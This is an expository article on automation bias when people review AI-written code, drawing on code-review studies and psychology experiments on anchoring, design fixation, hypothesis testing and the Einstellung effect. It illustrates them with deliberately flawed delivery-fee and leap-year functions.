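# Automation bias in human review of AI-generated code

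## Code review, machine-written code and the biases in question

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. It has become a practical concern in software development because AI systems now write a large share of new code, and the usual safeguard is code review, in which a person other than the author reads a proposed change and decides whether to accept it. Code review is decades older than AI coding tools. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) traces the study of the practice back to Fagan's 1976 paper on formal inspections, which required an expert panel and a group meeting. Most projects today use a lighter form, in which one or two colleagues each read the change on screen in their own time.

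### A review from start to finish

A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase, which its author submits for review and approval. Suppose an online shop wants to drop its delivery fee of 4.90 euros for orders of 50 euros or more. The author may be a developer or a coding agent, an AI system that plans, writes and tests code changes with little step-by-step direction. Either way, the pull request opens with a short description and a link to the ticket where the shop set out the rule. Below that the reviewer sees the diff, a display of the lines that the author removed and added:

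```
  def delivery_fee(total):
-     return 4.90
+     if total > 50:
+         return 0
+     return 4.90
```

The author has also added two tests. One checks that a 60-euro order incurs no charge, and the other that a 20-euro order incurs a charge of 4.90 euros. A server runs both tests, and both pass.

According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), reviewers inspect the changed code, verify that the tests cover it and consult the issue that prompted it. In its *Reviewer Guidance*, Microsoft asks them to read every changed line and to judge the business logic, the tests and the readability of the design. In the shop's case the ticket matters most, because the rule covers an order of exactly 50 euros and `total > 50` leaves that order out. Neither test checks that amount, so the passing tests don't show whether the code handles it correctly.

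A reviewer who notices this attaches a comment to the line. The author changes `>` to `>=` and resubmits, and the reviewer reads the change again. Beller and colleagues call each such pass a review round; a change may need one or many. On GitHub, a website where many projects keep their code, a reviewer ends a review with one of three decisions, according to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*: "comment" leaves general feedback, "request changes" flags something to fix, and "approve" signals that the change is ready to merge into the main code. Where a project requires reviews, nobody can merge a pull request until it has a set number of approvals from people with the right permissions, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*. An approval therefore gives permission but doesn't record which lines the reviewer read or which cases they thought through.

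### What reviewers comment on

Reviewers comment mostly on how easy the code will be to read and change, and much less on wrong behaviour. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, the source of the standard figures, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) classified 388 findings from nine reviews at a software company and 371 from 23 student reviews. They counted a defect as functional if it might make the system fail when the code runs, and as an evolvability defect if it made the code harder to understand or modify, more error-prone or less compliant with standards. Excluding false positives, evolvability defects made up 77% of the company's findings and 85% of the students'. They classed doubtful cases as functional, so their tie-breaking cannot explain the imbalance.

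Beller and colleagues found nearly the same split by counting the changes developers made to code under review, whereas Mäntylä and Lassenius had counted the issues reviewers raised. Of more than 1,400 changes in two open-source projects, between 69% and 81%, depending on the sample, concerned maintainability. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015) reported in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* that about 15% of review comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect and at least half concerned maintainability.

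Two explanations fit these numbers. Functional faults may be scarce by the time a reviewer sees the code, since in both of Mäntylä and Lassenius's settings the developers had already tested their work. Or the faults may be present but hard to see. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* points out that a reviewer can often comment on naming or documentation from the diff alone, whereas finding a functional defect requires understanding the whole change and reasoning about how it will behave. Familiarity with the code seems to help. Czerwonka and colleagues found that developers judged only 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, but about 67% by the reviewer's third visit. Lack of interest is a poor explanation, because practitioners in a survey by Turzo and Bosu, summarised in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained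 Review Comment Classification* (2025), ranked comments on functional defects, validation and logic among the most useful, and comments on documentation and layout lower.

The balance looks different at first sight for agent-written code. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (Haider and Zimmermann, 2026) used a language model to sort 19,007 review comments on agent-written pull requests. Functional correctness, logic and feature development accounted for 38.5% of the comments, while refactoring, documentation and styling accounted for 10% to 14% each. These figures do not establish that people find more wrong behaviour in AI-written code. The largest category includes suggestions about features and implementation approach, some of which the older studies would have counted as maintainability. AI agents also wrote 72% of the review comments on agent-written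 changes, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), which drew on the same collection of pull requests. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) separated human reviewers from automated ones and found that 49% to 55% of the human comments concerned improvements to clarity, style and structure, which is closer to the older findings.

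### How much code AI systems write

The highest published share of AI-written code comes from Anthropic, which makes and sells the Claude models. In the papers for its stock market listing, the company stated that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported the figure in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), and also reported that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as the daily average for 2024. Anthropic is not a typical employer of programmers. Zhong and colleagues cite earlier company reports of about 30% of new code at Google and Microsoft.

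These percentages don't measure how much of the code a person read before it was added, though reviewers' workload has grown with the volume of code. They do show that developers now spend their time differently. A developer who writes `delivery_fee` has to decide what happens at exactly 50 euros, whereas a reviewer sees a decision that another person or an AI has already made. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, describes the difference as a missing control gate. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code unaided must first understand it, or the change will probably fail. But a reviewer can wrongly believe they understand a change that has passed its tests and approve it, and no objective check exposes the mistake.

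### The biases, with examples

Research on automation bias divides the resulting mistakes into two types. A commission error means accepting or acting on wrong output from an automated system. A reviewer commits one by approving `if total > 50:` because the agent that wrote it is usually right. An omission error means missing a problem because the automated system did not point it out. A reviewer would make one if the refund routine elsewhere in the shop's code still contained `refund = total + 4.90`, which refunds customers with free delivery a fee they never paid, and the reviewer did not think to check it because the agent's summary of its change didn't mention refunds. Spinellis gives a duplicated routine as an example of commission, and a missing error handler or test as an example of omission.

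Anchoring is the tendency of a judgement to shift towards a value or solution seen beforehand, and it can occur without any machine involved. For example, a reviewer who would have allowed three retries of a failed payment reads `MAX_RETRIES = 10` and asks the author to lower it to eight. The comment looks like independent criticism, but the value already in the code influenced it.

Narrowed checking, which some researchers call narrow inquiry, means testing a proposed answer only on the cases it brings to mind, so that faults elsewhere go unseen. The reviewer tries `delivery_fee(60)` and `delivery_fee(20)`, the two cases in the author's tests, and never `delivery_fee(50)`. A related habit, positive testing, means checking a rule only on cases that should work under the rule. Someone who takes the rule to be "free above 50" may try 60, 80 and 200 euros and get the expected zero each time.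 The results would be the same under `>` and `>=`, so adding more tests above 50 would not show which version is right.

Any of these habits can lead a reviewer to miss the same fault. If a reviewer approves `total > 50`, an observer cannot tell from the approval whether the reviewer trusted the agent, followed the tests or was just tired.

### Seeing a solution and knowing who made it

Discussions of AI-written code often conflate two questions: whether seeing any finished solution weakens a person's checking, and whether believing that a machine wrote it weakens checking further. Researchers measure the first effect by comparing people who read a finished answer with people who work the problem out themselves. They measure the second by giving everyone the same code and varying only the origin label, which tells reviewers whether a person or an AI system wrote it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time*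 (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used the second method. Human programmers wrote all the code, but every participant saw parts of it labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool. The researchers rotated the labels, so that a passage labelled for some participants was unlabelled for others.

Seeing a finished solution could make developers more likely to miss a fault, even if the AI label has no effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 developers write `delivery_fee` from the ticket and 80 handle the 50-euro order correctly. Another 100 review the faulty version under a colleague's name, and 50 notice the fault. A further 100 review the same lines under an AI label, and 50 again notice it. In this example the label made no difference, but seeing the finished code lowered the success rate by 30 percentage points, though writing a line correctly and spotting a wrong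 one are somewhat different tasks.

Such a result would not be surprising. A reviewer who reads `total > 50` sees a boundary already chosen before thinking about what it should be, whoever wrote the line. Beliefs about the author affect the review by raising or lowering the reviewer's trust. One reviewer may relax because the tool is usually right, while another slows down because it has made things up before, and across a group these effects may cancel out. Even if reviewers generally became more suspicious, it might not help much, because they could study the changed lines for twice as long and still never open the refund routine.

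The distinction affects what a project should do. With the figures above, hiding the origin label or urging reviewers to distrust AI would not help, but asking them to list the boundary cases before they open the diff might. AI would still contribute to missed faults, because it has developers reading code they would once have written themselves. However, the 50 reviewers who missed the fault under the AI label would not be evidence of automation bias, since just as many missed it under a colleague's name.

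When an AI really wrote the code, the code itself also differs. Spinellis argues that language models produce text that looks plausible even when it is wrong, which would make their faults harder to see than a tired colleague's mistakes. An experiment that compares real AI and human code therefore mixes the effect of this difference with the effect of the reviewer's beliefs about who wrote it.

### Detection rates, false alarms and approvals

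The most direct measure of missed faults is the detection rate, the share of the faults present that a reviewer reports. It is easily confused with the share of comments that concern faults, which can be low whether detection is good or poor. Suppose a reviewer leaves 20 comments on a change with five faults, and three of the comments each identify a different fault. Only 15% of the comments concern faults, the proportion that Czerwonka and colleagues gave for Microsoft, but the reviewer has found 60% of the faults. The blog Entropic Thoughts makes a similar argument in response to the Microsoft paper, citing an older estimate that review finds an additional 60% of defects for 15% more time.

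Studies that report a detection rate should also report the number of false positives, or reported problems that aren't real, because a reviewer who objected to every line would find every fault. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite a study by Siy and Votta in which 22% of the findings from code inspections were false positives. Suppose labelling code as AI-generated raises the number of faults that reviewers report from six in ten to eight in ten, but also raises their false positives from two to twelve. The reviewers have become more willing to report problems, but it is doubtful whether they have become any better at telling sound code from faulty code.

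Approval rates don't measure how many changes were faulty or how many of the faulty ones reviewers caught. Reviewers who approve 90 of 100 pull requests may have caught every faulty one if there were ten, but they approved at least 30 faulty ones if there were 40. A higher approval rate for AI-written changes could also come from laxer reading, easier tasks or better code.

A lack of recorded comments or changes is just as ambiguous. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites studies of rubber-stamp reviewing that found no comments on 64.7% of pull requests and a "looks good to me" on 18%. In two of Beller and colleagues' three samples, more than half of the tasks passed review without changes. The developers of one sample explained that a well-rehearsed team of two did much of the work; for the other, the researchers suspected less strict reviewing. Duma and colleagues found no recorded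 review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories, but a maintainer can read a change, run it and merge it without leaving a record of the review. In repositories with both kinds of author, 35% of human-written pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 29% of agent-written ones.

Researchers get around the problem by using seeded faults, which are errors they put into code on purpose to see who finds them. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, injected 48 issues into 12 small programs, so they knew the total number to be found. Most of those issues, 78% in the Java programs and 64% in the Python ones, concerned maintainability, so a detection rate over all 48 mostly measures how often reviewers find maintainability issues. Khojah and colleagues also planted faults, but only to make the task realistic. They did not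 score who found them, and their eye-tracking data measure how long and how closely reviewers looked at the code.

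## Laboratory experiments on anchoring

Anchoring experiments are the longest-running research on how seeing an answer affects the answer people then give. In the classic experiment, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Using the wheel separated the effect of seeing a proposal from any belief about who made it. Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw a 10 and 45% in the group that saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

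A common measure of its strength, from Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), is the anchoring index:

```
         mean estimate after high anchor − mean estimate after low anchor
index =  ----------------------------------------------------------------
                            high anchor − low anchor
```

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors did. Calculated with medians instead of means, the index for the wheel experiment is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36.

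People can also anchor on their own work. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the median answer was 2,250. Students who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that the students multiplied the first few numbers and guessed the rest from there. A developer who writes `delivery_fee` alone can therefore still anchor on a first idea.

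### Two explanations

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start at the anchor, move away from it and stop too early. Suppose someone has to say whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 1,200 miles and then estimate its length. They decide it is longer, try 1,500, and stop if that sounds right, even though the river is 2,320 miles long. Many values sound right to people who don't know the answer, so they tend to settle on one near the anchor.

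Epley and Gilovich found support for this account when people supply the anchor themselves. Someone who doesn't know when George Washington became president may start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and count upwards. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), participants described adjusting from anchors of this kind but not from numbers the experimenter had provided.

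Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, proposed a different mechanism, selective accessibility. On their account, a person who reads "1,200 miles" considers whether the river might be about that long, which brings to mind facts that fit and are still fresh when the person makes an estimate. *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* describes the first step as positive hypothesis testing, which would make anchoring closely related to positive testing and narrowed checking. A reviewer who wonders whether `total > 50` could be right would think of a 60-euro order, which fits, sooner than a 50-euro order, which doesn't.

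The explanations lead to different expectations about what should weaken anchoring:

| | If people stop adjusting too early | If the anchor brings fitting evidence to mind |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Should help, because people can adjust further | Should help little, because the contrary evidence still doesn't come to mind |
| Effort | Should help, because people take more steps before they stop | Should help only if people spend it looking for contrary evidence |
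| Expertise | Should help, because fewer values seem plausible | Should help only if experts also recall what speaks against the anchor |

### Experiments that test the explanations

For years the evidence on effort favoured selective accessibility. Rewards for accuracy moved people further from anchors they had generated themselves but hardly at all from anchors provided by an experimenter. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, found another reason for the difference. People who start from a self-generated anchor such as 1776 know that the answer is later, but people who are given an anchor often don't know which way to adjust and may worry that they have already gone too far. When students estimated the distance from Detroit to Phoenix from an anchor of 1,200 miles, only 27% thought they had adjusted too little, compared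 with 51% of students who had learned that the true distance was shorter.

Simmons and colleagues then asked 249 students ten such questions and offered some of them a chance to win $100 for accuracy. The prize weakened anchoring on all ten questions among students who knew which way to adjust from the anchor, and had no effect among those who didn't. In a further experiment, 127 students revised their first answers for a prize. They moved away from absurd anchors but, if anything, slightly back towards plausible ones. Code reviewers usually see plausible values and don't know which way to adjust them. For example, a reviewer who sees `MAX_RETRIES = 10` and resolves to be more careful still doesn't know whether ten is too many or too few.

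Later experiments have cast doubt on both explanations. If people adjust step by step, a time limit should leave them closer to the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four preregistered studies, with hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance and 898 participants in all. None showed an effect of time. In the largest, participants under time pressure took about 4 seconds per answer and the others about 10, yet the anchors influenced both groups to a similar degree.

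Warning people about anchoring does not reliably reduce it either. Epley and Gilovich had reported that a warning made people adjust further from anchors they had generated themselves, but the experiment had only 48 participants. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues repeated the work in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects* (2024) and found that neither a warning nor a distracting second task changed the strength of anchoring. Kroworsch and colleagues (2021) also found no effect of warnings, according to the replication record for *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*.

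The selective accessibility account attributes anchoring to one-sided evidence, so it predicts that asking people for reasons against the anchor should help. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, reported that it did. But people who list counterarguments may also adjust further from the anchor, so the result doesn't rule out the adjustment account. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, ran four experiments with a test they considered distinctive of selective accessibility and a fifth with another method. They found no evidence for the mechanism in any of the five, though anchoring itself was robust.

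The most recent large test gives some support to the adjustment explanation. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered project with 1,968 participants, found stronger anchoring when people had a second task and weaker anchoring after attempts to reduce the bias. Incentives and information about direction had little or no effect, which is hard to reconcile with Simmons and colleagues' results. The metastudy used only anchors that the experimenter provided, whereas Epley and Gilovich's results on warnings concerned anchors that people generated themselves, so the findings on distraction need not contradict each other. No explanation yet fits all the data, and a project that relied on warnings alone to protect its reviewers would have little evidence that they work.

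### Estate agents and judges

Most anchoring experiments ask students about things they know little about. Northcraft and Neale (1987) instead tested estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, in a study that Plous describes in *Anchoring and Adjustment*. The agents had 20 minutes to tour a house and received a ten-page packet with the usual information, including recent sales nearby. Only the list price differed between packets. For a house with an official appraisal of $135,000, their own average appraisals were:

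| List price in the packet | Average appraisal by the agents |
|---|---|
| $119,900 | $114,204 |
| $129,900 | $126,772 |
| $139,900 | $125,041 |
| $149,900 | $128,754 |

The agents' appraisals rose by $14,550 between the lowest and highest list prices, which differed by $30,000, giving an anchoring index of just under 0.5. Most of that rise came between the two lowest prices. Above $129,900, the appraisals barely changed with the list price.

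On average, the agents considered every list price too high, but the prices still influenced them. Similarly, a reviewer who objects to ten retries and suggests eight could still be influenced by the original number. Only about one in ten agents named the list price among their top three considerations, although Plous notes that some may have been reluctant to admit using it. Reviewers may also fail to report what influenced their decisions.

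A list price normally carries information about a house, so it is reasonable for an agent to give it some weight. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) tested anchors without this justification. Experienced legal professionals decided a sentence after seeing a demand for a particular prison term. In one study the demand came from an irrelevant source, in another the participants knew it was random, and in a third they produced it themselves by throwing dice. Each time their sentences moved towards the demand, and expertise did not reduce the effect. According to the financial site interest.co.nz, those who rolled a 9 gave an average of 8 months and those who rolled a 3 gave 5 months, which works out at an anchoring index of 0.5.

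Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, found that misleading numbers also affected decisions in studies with over six hundred trial judges in three countries. The cases were hypothetical, but the results make it unlikely that professional experience alone makes people immune to them.

Knowledge may reduce anchoring more when it determines the answer. In the metastudy, people who rated their own knowledge of a question higher showed less anchoring. But no fact makes six months the only correct criminal sentence, and two competent real estate agents can value a house differently. Code review includes both questions with a definite answer and questions of judgment. The shop's ticket sets free delivery from 50 euros, so a reviewer who has read it and applies it to an order of exactly 50 euros has only one plausible answer. The right number of retries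 for a failed payment is more a matter of judgment, as a criminal sentence is.

### Which results replicated

Anchoring on a number that people explicitly consider is one of the most reliable effects in psychology. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 measurements and found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. The effect remained large after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more often than null ones. It was weaker or absent when the number was random, measured something other than what people were estimating, or just happened to be nearby. *Anchoring in economics*, a review of 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for something, found only a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported.

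The anchoring claims that failed to replicate concern numbers that people had no reason to think about. In *Incidental environmental anchors*, Critcher and Gilovich (2008) reported that numbers in the surroundings shift people's estimates, so that diners, for example, would pay more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. Many Labs 2, a large replication project, repeated one of the experiments and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.30 in the original. Shanks and colleagues (2020), in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?*, found no significant effect of such numbers either, although the standard two-question procedure produced the usual anchoring effect. The two preregistered replications by Röseler, Schütz and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence against subliminal anchoring*, also found no effect of numbers flashed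 too quickly for people to notice.

These failures help show which parts of a pull request could act as anchors. The ticket number and the number of changed lines probably don't. A proposed retry limit meets every condition for a strong effect, because the reviewer has to consider it, it is plausible, and it answers the question at issue.

But such a value also deserves some weight, because if an author usually picks sensible limits, a reviewer who leans towards the author's number will usually be closer to the right value than one who ignores it. The wheel and dice experiments show that people are influenced by numbers that deserve no weight. They don't measure how much of a reviewer's agreement with a competent author is mistaken, which depends on how often the reviewer agrees when the author is wrong.

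*Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* drew on more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found no dependable way to tell which individuals are more prone to anchoring, so there is no known way to select reviewers who resist it.

### From numbers to code

The experiments apply almost directly to numbers in code, such as timeouts, retry limits and price thresholds. They also apply to numerical ratings. Experiments on code review have tested anchored ratings of readability, as well as reviews that start from a machine's comments. But most of a code change is not a quantity. The delivery fee is wrong because `>` should be `>=`, and a reviewer's answer cannot fall partway between the two.

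If anchoring affects such a judgement, it has to work differently, for instance by making the given solution seem more acceptable or by keeping alternatives from coming to mind. Insufficient adjustment is hard to extend to this case because there is no scale to move along. Selective accessibility carries over best, since the evidence that fits a solution need not be numerical, but Harris and colleagues could not confirm that explanation.

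Another reason for caution is that anchoring can depend on the form of the answer. In one of the four studies of time pressure, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues had participants choose between two answers instead of typing a number, and the anchoring effect disappeared. A reviewer who must approve a change or request another version also chooses from a short list. However, the study had only 60 participants and allowed them one second for some of their answers, so it is weak evidence about a review that takes half an hour.

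Plous cites an experiment by Quattrone and colleagues (1984) as a case of anchoring without numbers. Participants who read an essay for or against the SALT II arms control treaty shifted their opinions toward the essay's position. However, the essay's arguments may simply have persuaded them.

### Design fixation

A closer match to code comes from engineering research on design fixation, the tendency of designers to repeat features of an example they have seen. Jansson and Smith (1991) asked student designers, working alone, for ideas for a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. Some students received only the brief, while others also saw a picture of an existing solution with deliberate flaws, such as features that contradicted the brief. Those who saw the picture tended to repeat its features, including the flawed ones, even when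 instructed to avoid particular features.

For the coffee cup task, the researchers counted how many designs would leak and how many used a straw or mouthpiece. The experiments in *Design fixation* were small. One compared 15 students without an example to 16 with one, and another tested 13 professional engineers from a large company in Texas, who were also susceptible to fixation.

Later work confirmed the effect, but not for everyone. Purcell and Gero repeated the experiment and found that mechanical engineers fixated on the examples while industrial designers did not, possibly because of differences in training. Results on warnings also conflict. Perttula and Sipilä (2007) explicitly told participants not to reproduce the examples, but this didn't help. Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013), in *Overcoming Design Fixation Through Education and Creativity Methods*, had better results when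 they taught 12 student teams about fixation, using Jansson and Smith's design problems.

These experiments resemble code review more closely than the wheel-of-fortune experiment does. The example is a complete solution, its flaw can violate a written requirement, and the control group works from the requirement alone. The equivalent in code would be a developer who has the shop's ticket, which says "50 euros or more", but sees `total > 50` and writes `>` again in the refund routine.

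However, Jansson and Smith asked people to produce designs and measured what they copied, rather than asking them to find the flaws in the picture. A student might put a straw in the cup without asking whether the brief allows it, yet spot the problem at once if asked to criticize the same drawing. How often people copy a flaw therefore doesn't measure how often they would miss it in a review.

Fixation is more directly relevant when a reviewer has to come up with something, such as another way to write the function or a test case that the author left out. A reviewer who has just read tests for 60 and 20 euros may think of 70 and 10 next, much as the students drew another cup with a straw. This is an inference from experiments on designing bicycle racks and coffee cups, and Purcell and Gero's results for industrial designers are a reason not to assume that it holds for every profession.

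## Laboratory experiments on how people check a proposed answer

Unlike the designers in the fixation experiments, a reviewer mainly has to decide how to test an existing answer. Psychologists have studied this kind of checking since 1960, mostly with number puzzles, chess positions and medical images. None of the experiments below used code or varied who participants thought had produced the answer, so they are relevant only to the effect of having an answer in mind.

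### The number-rule task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The students wrote down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

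The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. But a student who saw 2, 4, 6 might guess a narrower rule, such as "going up by two". Every set that goes up by two is also in increasing order, so the student could try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and keep hearing "yes" indefinitely.

Six students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong, and one never announced a rule. On average, the successful students tried eight sets before announcing a rule, and the others tried fewer than four. Fifteen of the 22 never tried a set that conflicted with a reason they had already given.

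One 19-year-old first tried 8, 10, 12; 14, 16, 18; 20, 22, 24; and 1, 3, 5, and announced that each number was two more than the last. Told that this was wrong, she tried 2, 6, 10 and 1, 50, 99 and announced that the middle number was the mean of the other two. After two more evenly spaced sets, she announced that the gaps were equal, which is almost the same rule in other words. She did not find the answer until she tried 1, 4, 9, which has unequal gaps, 17 minutes after she started.

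Being told they were wrong helped many of the students. Of the 22 whose first rule was wrong, ten gave the correct rule on their second attempt. But as Wason pointed out, in real life there is no authority to tell people whether an inference is right. A reviewer who approves `total > 50` may not learn of the mistake until a customer with a 50-euro order complains.

The students may have treated the task like the number-series puzzles in intelligence tests, which have one correct continuation, and so assumed that only one rule could fit. Wason considered this and replied that the students' method was what mattered, because it tended to keep them from finding the right rule whatever they assumed. His reply is fair, but he had designed the task so that this method would fail.

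A bigger difficulty in applying the result to code review is that the students were testing their own ideas. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989) compared the number task with one in which students only had to assess a hypothesis. They consistently tried to disprove the hypothesis in the assessment task, but switched to another strategy when they also had to come up with it. This is encouraging for code review, because reviewers assess a solution that somebody else wrote. However, a reviewer also has to form an idea of what the code does and what it is for, and may do as little to disprove that idea as Wason's students did to disprove theirs.

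### When positive testing is sensible

The students in the number task relied on positive testing, which means trying cases that fit their own rule. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that this is often a good strategy. In their view, earlier writers had confused testing cases that your rule excludes with testing the cases most likely to prove you wrong. The two coincide in Wason's task only because of how he designed it.

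Call the cases that a rule accepts *h* and the cases that it ought to accept *t*. A positive test reveals an error if it happens to pick a wrongly accepted case, and a negative test does so if it picks a wrongly rejected one. The chances are:

```
z+ = P(not t | h)    share of accepted cases that are wrong
z- = P(t | not h)    share of rejected cases that are wrong
```

If the rule accepts about the right number of cases, then it wrongly rejects about as many as it wrongly accepts, and the ratio of the two chances depends only on how common the target is:

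```
z+ / z-  ≈  (1 - P(t)) / P(t)
```

Suppose a filter checks 1,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. It flags 100 payments and is right about 80 of them. The filter is then wrong about 20 of the 100 flagged payments (20%) and 20 of the 900 unflagged ones (about 2%), so checking a flagged payment is nine times as likely to reveal an error. Klayman and Ha argued that people mostly form hypotheses about uncommon things, such as the causes of a rare illness, and that in those cases positive testing, like checking the flagged payments, finds mistakes faster.

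Which cases to check also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. In one of their examples, a personnel director who worries more about hiring an incompetent person than about overlooking a competent one should examine the people judged competent. With a dangerous infectious disease, it makes more sense to re-examine people who tested negative, because a missed case does more harm than an unnecessary treatment.

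The argument fails when a rule is too narrow. If everything the rule accepts is correct, *z+* is zero, and no number of positive tests will reveal the error. A student who believed the rule was "going up by two" was in this position. If the rule is too broad, accepting everything it should and more, *z-* is zero and only positive tests can reveal the error.

### A leap-year function

A short function shows how this works in code. The `%` sign gives the remainder after division, so the function returns true when a year divides by 4 and does not divide by 100:

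```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0
```

The calendar has one more provision. Years that divide by 100 are ordinary years unless they also divide by 400, so 1900 was an ordinary year and 2000 was a leap year. In any 400 consecutive years, the function and a simpler version compare with the calendar as follows:

| Rule | Years accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
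|---|---|---|---|
| Divides by 4 | 100 | 3 | 0 |
| Divides by 4 and not by 100 | 96 | 0 | 1 |
| Full calendar rule | 97 | 0 | 0 |

A reviewer who tries 1996, 2024 and 2028 gets "true" each time, which is correct. Every year that the function accepts is a leap year, so testing more of the years it accepts will never reveal an error. Klayman and Ha's approximation would have favoured such tests, since under a quarter of all years are leap years and the function accepts almost the right number. But the approximation assumes that the function wrongly accepts some years and wrongly rejects others, and this function's only error is to reject a leap year.

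Testing rejected years at random would hardly be better, because the function rejects 304 years in every 400 and is wrong about only one of them. It correctly rejects 2023, 2025 and 1900, so the reviewer has to test a year such as 2000 to find the error. Someone who doesn't remember the full rule could still find such a year by asking which years the `% 100` condition excludes, since there are only four in every 400.

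The simpler function in the table is too broad. It wrongly accepts 1900, but all the years it rejects are ordinary years, so a reviewer who had learned to test only rejected cases would miss the error. Reviewers seldom know in advance whether code is too narrow or too broad, so they need to test both accepted and rejected cases. The shop's `total > 50` is too narrow, like the other leap-year function.

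People find it easier to test both the cases that fit a rule and the cases that don't when each kind has a name. Klayman and Ha describe an experiment by Tweney and colleagues (1980), who kept Wason's rule but labeled each set of numbers "DAX" or "MED" instead of telling participants that it did or didn't fit. Participants made even fewer negative tests than usual, yet they did much better. They treated MED as having its own rule and looked for examples of it, which led them to sets they would otherwise have ignored. By the same logic, a code reviewer who asks what makes a year ordinary rather than a leap year might try 1900 and 2000, though none of these experiments used code.

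### Chess experts who looked for a better move

People can miss a fault by choosing the wrong tests, or by believing they are searching widely while their attention stays on the solution they already have in mind. Luchins (1942) gave people a series of problems they could solve with one method, then a similar-looking problem that needed a different, shorter method. Many said the last problem was insoluble, although people who had not seen the earlier problems solved it quickly. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

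*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes a test for the effect in expert chess players. The researchers showed the players a position and asked for the shortest way for White to win. White could win with the smothered mate, a five-move sequence that every good player knows, or with a less familiar three-move sequence. All the players soon saw the smothered mate and said they were looking for something shorter.

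Those who failed to find it then saw the same position with one bishop moved, which made the smothered mate impossible and left the three-move win intact. The researchers also gave this second version to weaker players. The percentages who found the three-move win were:

| Skill level | Smothered mate possible | Smothered mate blocked |
|---|---|---|
| International Master | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 18% | 100% |
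| Candidate Master | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average player) | not tested | 0% |

Candidate Masters did no better when the familiar solution was on the board than average players did when it was not. The familiar solution lowered players' performance by about three standard deviations of skill at each of the three expert levels. If two players differed by that much, the weaker one would almost never win a game against the stronger.

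To find out why, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, recorded where players looked. The players reported that they were searching for a better solution, but their eyes kept returning to the parts of the board relevant to the one they had already found. In the later account, Bilalić and colleagues add that these players were Candidate Masters and that none of them found the shorter win, whereas everyone in a second group found it when shown the version with the bishop moved. The players' reports were presumably sincere. If the same happens in code review, a reviewer's statement that they looked for alternatives is weak evidence that they did.

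The smothered mate was a sound way to win, however, so the players missed a better move, not an error. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested positions in which the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and their attention gradually shifted away from it. This is reassuring only to the extent that the fault is visible. A strong player can see what a blunder leads to within a move or two, whereas `year % 100 != 0` looks like careful programming and gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 1999.

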